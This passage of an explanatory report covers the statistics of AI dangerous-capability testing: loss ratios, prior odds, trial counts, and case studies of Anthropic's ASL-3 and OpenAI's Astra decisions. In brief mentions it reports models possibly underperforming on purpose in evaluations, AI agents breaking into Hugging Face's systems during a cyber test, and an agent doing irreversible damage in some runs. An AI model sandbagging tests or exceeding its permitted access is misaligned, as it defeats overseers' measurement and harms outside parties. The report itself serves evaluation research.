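| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the published version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the convention is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient for milder ones.

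The harm from each error explains only part of the difference. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, which justifies a lenient level. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is worse, but only by a factor of about 1.4. Its optimal level is so low mainly because the disease is common enough to justify a large trial, which makes both errors rare.

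Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backward from the convention to find how bad each kind of error would have to be for it to be optimal. A trial with a 2.5 percent significance level and 90 percent power would suit a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Such a disease would be milder than any of the 25 they studied. Their formula implies that approving a useless drug for it is about three times as bad as rejecting a working one.

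The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of diseases. The model sets the harm of rejecting a working drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug were a complete cure, but its trials are designed to detect a fairly small effect. The severity scale also depends on value judgments. It gives terminal cancer without medication a weight of 0.519 and mild anemia a weight of 0.005, and no laboratory measurement could show that the first is about 100 times as bad as the second.

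The same backward reasoning applies to capability tests. In the infrastructure example, 100 attempts with a pass mark of five came close to the proposed standard of 95 percent power at a 5 percent significance level. That mark minimizes expected loss only if *L* × *O* lies between about 1 and 6. For someone with even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, the best mark is three. Moving from five to three lowers the chance of a miss from 2.4 to 0.2 percent and raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to 32 percent.

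A fixed convention still has the advantages that people can apply it without agreeing on costs or prior odds, and that a company can't adjust it after seeing a disappointing result. But a developer could also prevent such adjustments by committing to a loss ratio before the test. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, allows something similar. It describes 2.5 percent as the norm for conventional trials, but for trials that formally combine new data with prior information, it lets companies propose criteria that minimize expected loss, counting both the approval of ineffective drugs and the rejection of effective ones.

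### Disputed prior odds

The drug model is very sensitive to the assumption of even odds. If a new drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50 percent, the optimal significance level rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to argue for optimistic odds, and so does an AI company that wants to release a model. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) raise this concern in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* and propose stating the prior information clearly and showing readers how much it influences the result. The FDA also suggests starting from deliberately skeptical assumptions in some cases, such as when similar drugs have repeatedly failed.

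Prior odds are harder to justify for AI models than for drugs, because drug regulators have records of many earlier trials, while developers have tested only a few generations of comparable models. Kaur would have developers publish both the prior odds and the loss ratio with every clean result. They could also publish the prior probability of danger above which they would not release the model. After 520 failures, someone with a loss ratio of 100 should release the model only if they had thought danger less than about 12 percent likely before the test, or 58 percent with a loss ratio of 10. Readers can compare these limits with their own estimate of the prior probability without accepting the developer's. The limits also show that a clean result that justified releasing one model may not justify releasing its successor, if the successor was more likely to be dangerous before the test.

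### Extreme losses and precaution

The method can still work when the loss ratio is very large. If every plausible estimate of the ratio is far above 13.7, 520 clean trials starting from even odds are not enough, whatever the exact figure. A very large ratio becomes a problem when tiny probabilities of enormous losses determine the answer.

Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether collider experiments could create a particle that would destroy the Earth. One team put the probability below 1 in 50 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) points out that this bound still allows 120 expected deaths, and that another team's most conservative bound allows 60,000. Kent argues that consistency with policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 1 in a million billion per year, even if future generations are ignored.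 Counting them, and giving extra weight to very large disasters, could lower the acceptable risk by many more orders of magnitude. When the acceptable risk is this low, the chance of a mistake in the physicists' reasoning matters more than the probability they calculated.

Expected loss may not be finite. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is always a fifth as likely. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Capping the loss at the death of everyone alive makes the total finite, but most of it then comes from the largest disasters, which people know least about. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others, who concluded that strong precaution is justified when deep uncertainty about catastrophe makes standard calculations fail.

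One form of precaution is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would block almost any release, since no finite test reduces the probability of danger to zero. The rule can also fail to give a clear answer, because holding back a model that could have stopped a disaster has a terrible worst case too.

A more workable rule sets a ceiling on the probability of danger, whatever the benefits of release. With a loss ratio of 100, a ceiling of 1 percent leads to nearly the same decisions as minimizing expected loss. The two rules can lead to different decisions when the harm from delay changes. Suppose that attackers are exploiting flaws that the model could help defenders fix, so that holding it back needlessly now does ten times as much harm and the loss ratio falls from 100 to 10. At a 6.8 percent probability of danger, minimizing expected loss would now mean releasing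 the model, but applying the ceiling would still mean holding it back.

Defenders of a ceiling can say that the people at risk never agreed to trade their safety for benefits that mostly go to others. A company that estimates the benefits of its own product also has a reason to exaggerate them. But the delay a ceiling causes can do more harm than the ceiling prevents, and choosing how high to set it is also a value judgment. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and including experts who have no stake in the experiment.

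Someone minimizing expected loss can be cautious too, by treating a disaster that kills a million people as more than a million times as bad as one death. This raises the loss ratio, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh any risk. Expected loss seems the better guide when harms are limited and people can roughly estimate them. When a miss could be catastrophic and the estimates are little more than guesses, a ceiling is easier to defend.

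### More than two options

Developers can usually do more than release a model or hold it back. Suppose they can add safeguards that prevent 90 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, but that burden legitimate users a fifth as much as a needless delay would. After the 520 clean trials, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the expected losses are:

| Loss ratio | Release | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
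|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 6.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The two people who disagreed about the release now make the same choice. But if the safeguards prevented less than about 89 percent of the harm, the person with a loss ratio of 100 would again hold the model. The developer therefore now needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

A developer can also choose who gets the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an xAI policy that a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use may be worth giving to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a mathematical model of attackers and defenders to compare a public release with one that gives defenders the newest AI model first. When both sides move from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attacks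 become more frequent but defenders are about as well off as before. The gap between the two sides matters more, and giving defenders a head start was the better choice at every cost the paper examined. The exact figures are uncertain because the inputs include estimates from a panel of language models, but the result shows that the loss ratio, and so the pass mark, can depend on the release plan.

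## Whether danger or safety has to be shown

A developer that uses the conventional 5 percent level instead of working out a loss ratio must first choose a default hypothesis. The 5 percent level limits only the chance of wrongly rejecting that default, which is a false alarm if the default is that the model is harmless and a miss if the default is that the model is dangerous.

In the infrastructure example, a dangerous model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and a harmless one in 2 percent. Evaluators who presume that a model is harmless flag it only if a harmless model would have less than a 5 percent chance of scoring as high. Evaluators who presume that it is dangerous clear it only if a dangerous model would have less than a 5 percent chance of scoring as low. Each rule keeps the chance of one kind of error below 5 percent, and the table gives the chance of the other kind.

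| Attempts | Harmless by default: chance of a miss | Dangerous by default: chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.6% | 100% |
| 20 | 67.7% | 100% |
| 30 | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| 50 | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 5.1% |

Whether evaluators presume harmlessness or danger matters most when the test is weak. With ten attempts, evaluators who presume harmlessness clear almost three-quarters of dangerous models. Those who presume danger can't clear any model, because even a dangerous one fails all ten attempts 35 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the first group judges a model dangerous at six successes and the second at five, so they disagree only about a model that succeeds exactly five times.

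Whether danger or safety has to be shown affects how hard a developer will try to improve a weak test. A company that wants to release its model benefits from a small test if the model is presumed harmless and from a large one if it is presumed dangerous. This is a good reason to make developers show safety, since they control the model and pay for most of the testing. But a presumption of danger delays harmless models wherever no good test exists, however unlikely the danger is. A developer that has settled on a loss ratio and prior odds can avoid choosing a presumption, because those two numbers determine the pass mark.

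### Non-inferiority margins

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials as a standard way to show that a difference is small enough to ignore. Suppose a new antibiotic has fewer side effects than the usual one, and its maker wants to show that it works about as well. An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that the two drugs work equally well, so a trial too small to detect a difference leaves that assumption in place. A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least a stated amount, called the margin, and the maker needs enough evidence to reject it.

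If each drug cures 36 of 40 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in cure rates (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 13 percentage points worse to 13 points better. If each cures 180 of 200, the interval shrinks to about 6 points either way. The larger trial shows non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. Showing it with a margin of 5 would take about 280 patients per group.

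Researchers have to state the margin before the trial, or they could pick one just wide enough for their results to pass. Earlier trials can help them choose it. If the usual antibiotic cures 30 more patients per 100 than a placebo, a margin of 30 would let a useless drug through. But deciding whether fewer side effects are worth 10 extra failures per 100 patients, or only 5, requires a judgment about what matters to patients.

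A capability test that presumes danger works the same way. In the infrastructure example, the default assumption is that the model succeeds at least 10 percent of the time, and the evaluators need a score low enough to reject it. In a trial that measures uplift, the margin would be the largest improvement in people's performance that the developer will tolerate. No finite trial can exclude every small improvement, so the margin can't be zero, and someone has to decide how much help to a would-be attacker is acceptable. A company may be reluctant to publish that figure.

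Non-inferiority trials also have a weakness that developers could easily copy. If researchers compare each new drug with the last one approved, every drug can be slightly worse than the one before, until most of the benefit is gone. Similarly, if a developer cleared every model whose success rate was at most 3 percentage points above its predecessor's, the rate could rise from 2 percent to 14 percent in four releases. Comparing every model with a fixed capability threshold avoids this.

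### Arguments from inability

A developer that has to show its model is safe needs an argument as well as a test score. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, lays out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and an inability argument claims that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. The institute notes that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use a capability test to show that a model is safe.

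The template has three steps:

1. List the ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Then concentrate on the easiest, since a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
2. Choose practice tasks that stand in for each kind of harm, and justify the choice with expert opinion or experiments.
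3. Test the model on those tasks and explain why the testing was good enough, including evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability and that it was not underperforming on purpose.

The institute considers this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small doubts then start to matter, such as whether the practice tasks are harder than real attacks or the threshold is too high. If evaluators think a model could do up to twice as well against real targets as in their tests, a measured success rate of 1 percent could mean a real rate of 2 percent, still far below a 10 percent threshold, but a measured rate of 6 percent could mean 12 percent, which is above it. Repeating the same tests won't resolve this doubt, because it is about the tests themselves. When scores are this close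 to the threshold, the institute says, the developer needs other arguments, such as evidence that its safeguards prevent misuse.

Inability arguments mostly rely on easy tests, which are informative only when a model fails them. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build one, but a model that answers them all may still be little use in a laboratory. A very hard test is informative only when a model passes it. The figures below are invented to show this pattern, and assume that before the test the model is as likely to be dangerous as not.

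| Test | Dangerous models that reach the pass mark | Harmless models that reach it | Probability of danger if the model falls short | Probability of danger if it reaches the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 2% | 62% |
| Hard | 60% | 1% | 29% | 98% |

As models improve, they start to pass the easy tests, and developers lose evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. Their decisions then depend largely on whether danger or safety has to be shown. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to make decisions in this position.

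### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing them because it expected that later models might need them, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not.

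Anthropic's policy at the time required the protections if a model had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore treated a model near the threshold as dangerous by default, much like a non-inferiority test without a stated margin. An earlier version had a numerical buffer, but Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict it confidently (Anthropic, 2026).

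Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described the worry as a novice terrorist using the model to make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out," but did not claim to know that it was risky. The company did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

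ASL-3 included automated filters to block detailed help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying something as large as the model would take long enough for staff to notice. Anthropic expected the filters to add moderate computing costs and occasionally block legitimate questions. It said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, the protections were still in place for the relevant models, and the company still described its evidence on biological risk as ambiguous.

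The second decision concerned AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it had, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

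Anthropic had anticipated this problem. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the February announcement. So although its verdict was negative, it did something close to what a positive one would have required. This made the decision less dependent on a subjective verdict, and it was practical because writing a report is much less of a burden than delaying a release. Two weeks later, the company rewrote its policy to require regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

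### Astra

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's delay as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

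The evidence later became much stronger. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded from these results and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system that Astra met the threshold, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule that out.

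*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, was less clear-cut. It reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts had seen attacks on hardened targets succeed, but the two companies tested different systems and may have meant different things by "hardened". A developer that presumed harmlessness could have cited Irregular's result as a reason not to call the model Critical.

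The precaution was expensive, though its exact cost is hard to separate from other spending. OpenAI estimated that monitoring models at work used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself, and after August 7 it extended that monitoring to all of Astra's use of tools. It also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, but those pauses also followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. The new checks could also block customers' legitimate security work.

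The UK institute published its own results on December 1, almost three months after Astra's release. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in, as they had in an earlier test. The original Astra took control of its target in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks the results support the Critical rating, because the models planned and carried out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

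For the test, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results therefore don't show that Astra could break into a real company unnoticed, though they do show that it could do much of what OpenAI had been unable to rule out in August.

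Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which shows with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds there at least 78 percent of the time. Twelve failures would have shown, with the same confidence, only that it succeeds less than 22 percent of the time. The institute was correspondingly cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

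### The zone of ambiguity

OpenAI's doubts about Astra lasted less than a month, while Anthropic's doubts about biology were unresolved after nine months. Much of the difference is probably due to how long the tests take. An evaluator can run an attack on a computer and see within hours whether it works, but finding out whether a model helps people make a virus takes a long laboratory trial.

Anthropic (2026) calls its position on biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests aren't enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

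Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It applied safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry.

The expected-loss calculation from the previous section helps explain why. With the same safeguards and a loss ratio of 10, adding the safeguards is better than releasing the model without them once the probability of danger exceeds about 2 percent. Holding the model back is better than releasing it with safeguards only if that probability exceeds 44 percent. A developer that can't rule out danger may well have good reason to add safeguards but far too little evidence to persuade a government to stop a release.

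Precaution is also easier to defend when the developer can undo it. Anthropic could relax its filters if later tests were reassuring, but nobody could undo an attack. Starting early gave the company time to find faults in the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. With Astra, acting on a doubt turned out to be right. Waiting for proof would have meant running some internal work on a Critical model without the stricter controls.

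The main objection is that a precautionary verdict gives outsiders very little information. "We cannot rule it out" is true whether the developer thinks the probability of danger is 3 percent or 60 percent. If a company would make that statement about every dangerous model and nine in ten harmless ones, someone who thought a model was 50 percent likely to be dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 53 percent after hearing it. The ten-attempt test that flags every model is an extreme case, because its verdict provides no information.

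The rule can also weaken a developer's reasons to keep investigating. Before safeguards are in place, a presumption of danger gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. Once they are in place and cost little, a long study can at best save the company a modest expense, and the public may never learn whether the danger was real. If the safeguards are expensive, the developer again has a reason to investigate, but it may also be tempted to change the rule. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but warned that one company might be unable to provide the protections it had planned for higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic gave this difficulty, the zone of ambiguity and an unfavorable political climate as its reasons for separating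 what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Developers could keep the precaution while publishing a rough probability of danger with each decision, the evidence that would lead them to lift the safeguards, and a date for the next test. OpenAI did part of this with Astra when it first announced a doubt and then gave a firmer verdict with supporting evidence. In biology, gathering the evidence may take longer than building the next model, but a published probability would at least let governments and other companies apply their own loss ratios.

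## How many trials a claim of absence needs

A run of failures puts an upper bound on a model's success rate, and that bound falls as the number of failed trials grows.

### From a clean result to an upper bound

The probabilities of independent failures multiply, so a model with success rate *p* fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the earlier example with 520 trials.

Evaluators turn a clean result into an upper bound by finding the success rate at which that result would have been surprising. If they count a probability of 5 percent as surprising, they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the 520 failures in the running example, the bound is 0.57 percent, or about one success in 174 attempts. A model with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing every time.

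A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 520 trials it gives 0.58 percent. The rule is less accurate for very small tests. After ten failures it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

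The probability that the model's success rate is below 0.57 percent depends partly on what people believed before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95 percent. Readers should also check whether a developer's published bound is one-sided or two-sided. Many statistical programs report a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end. For 520 failures, the upper end of that interval is 0.71 percent.

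By the same formula, to keep the chance of a miss at or below a chosen level, evaluators need at least ln(chosen level) / ln(1 − *p*) trials, where *p* is now the success rate that would make the model dangerous.

| Success rate that counts as dangerous | Clean trials for a miss below 5% | Clean trials for a miss below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
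| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the chance of a miss from 5 percent to 1 percent takes only about one and a half times as many trials, while testing for a success rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A developer that argues at length about the error tolerance but picks the dangerous success rate casually has therefore focused on the choice that has less effect on the size of the test.

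This reasoning also applies beyond language models. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, uses the same formula to calculate that about 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

### Choosing the rate to rule out

Even if a model's success rate is only one in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts with it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000), and someone who makes 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Far lower rates can matter for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and responds harmfully to one in a million, an average of one harmful response a day.

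Whether an attacker can use a rare success depends on how easily they can try again and recognize a success. Someone attacking a computer system can often run thousands of attempts against a copy of the target and keep the one that works. Someone with 1,000 laboratory protocols might need years to find the only correct one. A success rate of one in 1,000 could therefore be far too high for some cyberattacks but of little practical use for some biological attacks. The number of people likely to try and the damage a single success would do also matter.

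A test can't determine how many attempts attackers will make or what chance of a success is acceptable. Someone has to estimate the first and then decide the second, which takes the same kind of judgment as setting the loss ratio. A developer that can run only 299 trials has in effect chosen one in 100 as the rate to rule out, whether or not anyone there thinks that rate is tolerable.

### Tests that allow some successes

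A rule that flags a model after a single success will often flag models whose true success rate is well below the dangerous level. The next table compares three tests, each with just under a 5 percent chance of missing a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts.

| Trials | Pass mark (successes) | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
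| 299 | 1 | 25.9% | 77.7% |
| 473 | 2 | 8.2% | 68.5% |
| 628 | 3 | 2.6% | 60.8% |

A longer test can allow a stray success, so it clears nearly all models that succeed at a tenth of the dangerous rate. It still flags most models that succeed at half the dangerous rate. Clearing 80 percent of those would take roughly 1,900 trials.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, work out this kind of test in general. Their default hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning that its success rate is at or above a safety threshold. For a given number of trials, they calculate exactly how often the test would clear models with various true success rates. They apply the method to published evaluations and conclude that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The tests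 could easily have missed the capabilities, though this doesn't show that the models had them. The finding also depends on the thresholds that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi infer from the policy claims, which a developer could dispute by stating a different threshold.

They also propose saving trials by checking the evidence after each attempt, with a method called the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose that a dangerous model succeeds once in 100 attempts and a harmless one once in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of dangerous to harmless by 0.99/0.999, lowering it by just under 1 percent, and each success multiplies it by ten. For error rates of about 5 percent, the evaluator clears the model when the ratio falls to 1/19 and flags it when the ratio reaches 19.

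With these settings, a model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts. Offsetting one success takes about 254 more failures, and two successes in the first 185 attempts flag the model. The harmless model in this example needs about 410 attempts on average, roughly a third fewer than the 628-trial test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction at up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

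*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, proves a minimum for the average number of trials that any valid plan, even an adaptive one, needs when the agent never does the harmful thing. A simple plan with a fixed number of trials exceeds that minimum by at most one trial for each kind of test it includes. For a single task and a dangerous rate of one in 100, the minimum is about 298 trials and the fixed plan uses 299.

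Evaluators must also fix the stopping rule before they start. A team that reran the 299-trial test after any success could keep going until it got a run with none. With up to three runs, its chance of clearing a dangerous model would rise from 5 to 14 percent. To save money more legitimately, *CORE-RL* suggests extending a test only while the early results leave a realistic chance of meeting the target.

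### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used public test suites. The number of questions was the only fact about each suite used in the calculations. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, basing them loosely on published estimates.

In one part of the audit, Kaur tested whether a suite could detect that one model produces harm half as often as another, simulating each comparison 8,000 times at a 5 percent significance level. When the worse model's harm rate was 1 percent, power ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 questions, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7 percent. None reached the customary 80 percent, which would require about 3,679 questions for each model. When the worse model's rate was 8 percent, half the suites had enough power.

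Showing that one model's rate is low takes fewer questions. Kaur calls it false certification when a model with a real harm rate produces no harmful output in the whole test. These are some of the probabilities:

| True harm rate | 250 questions | 520 questions | 2,100 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
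| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 questions needed to rule out a rate of one in 100. None has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000, and ruling out one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 questions. If the dangerous rate were below about one in 70,000 and the acceptable rate were half the dangerous rate, a clean result on 100,000 questions would cut the odds of danger by less than half. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger test suites.

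A single success also means something different when the rates being compared are lower. One success in 520 trials favored the acceptable model when the choice was between rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, one success in the same number of trials raises an initial 50 percent probability of danger to 61 percent, while no successes lowers it only to 44 percent.

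The audit can't show which suites are better, as Kaur acknowledges. SafetyBench has the highest power, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the figure of 2,100 is for a Chinese-language subset. XSTest's 250 harmless questions test whether a model refuses too readily. Neither suite is designed to elicit harmful behavior, so increasing their power would not help find it. The power figures would also change with different assumed harm rates. The false-certification table is more robust because it gives the result for each possible rate instead of assuming one.

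Evaluators can also get stronger evidence by using a better test instead of asking more questions. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if the harm rate were one in 1,000 for dangerous models and one in 2,000 for acceptable ones. The campaign's rates are invented, and estimating real ones would require trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. The evaluators would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sent 100 messages, because each message would depend on the last reply.

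### Questions that resemble one another

Ordinary test questions often aren't independent either, since many come from the same few templates. A model that fails one version of a template will probably fail the rest, so ten such failures carry less information than ten failures on unrelated questions.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 520 prompts in the running example came from 52 templates with ten prompts each, even a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of 274.

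The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur advises against putting it into the exact formula for the upper bound. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own success rate. Under that model, a correlation of 0.1 raises the upper bound after 520 failures from 0.57 percent to about 0.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.74 raises it to about 3.1 percent.

A correlation that high is realistic for some tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for a small language model on grade-school math problems written from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much the model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. Error bars that assumed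 independent problems were almost the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

When correlation is high, writing more versions of the same problem adds little precision. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2 percent, so a team that wants more precision needs new templates. Correlation was low on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, where Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

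If a model fails every trial, its results have no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so evaluators have to get the estimate elsewhere. Qiu recommends using results from earlier models or a pilot test with at least 15 sources, and found that results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one on SWE-bench. The correlation still differed between systems, and a developer that uses an estimate from a weaker model is assuming that the new model's rare successes would cluster in the same way.

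Auditors must also decide how many times to run each task. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a capable AI agent did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task that it completed properly in the other 27. An auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84 percent chance of missing the problem, and would have needed 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But the auditor would learn nothing from those runs about untested tasks, so a fixed budget forces a choice between testing more tasks and running each one more times.

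Developers can hide these differences without meaning to. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for that rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

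### Error bars on small tests

Many published evaluations give a score with no error bar. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged researchers to include them and to adjust them when questions are related. The usual error bar for a success rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of trials that succeeded and *n* is the number of trials.

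This formula fails when a model never succeeds, which is the result a claim of absence relies on. In that case *s* is zero and the error bar has no width, which wrongly suggests that the true rate is known to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out this flaw and show that the error bars are also too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. Miller's recommended adjustment for related questions also failed on small samples. Qiu found the same weakness in another common correction, which resamples whole groups of questions. On SWE-bench, its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time with two software projects, and never with one.

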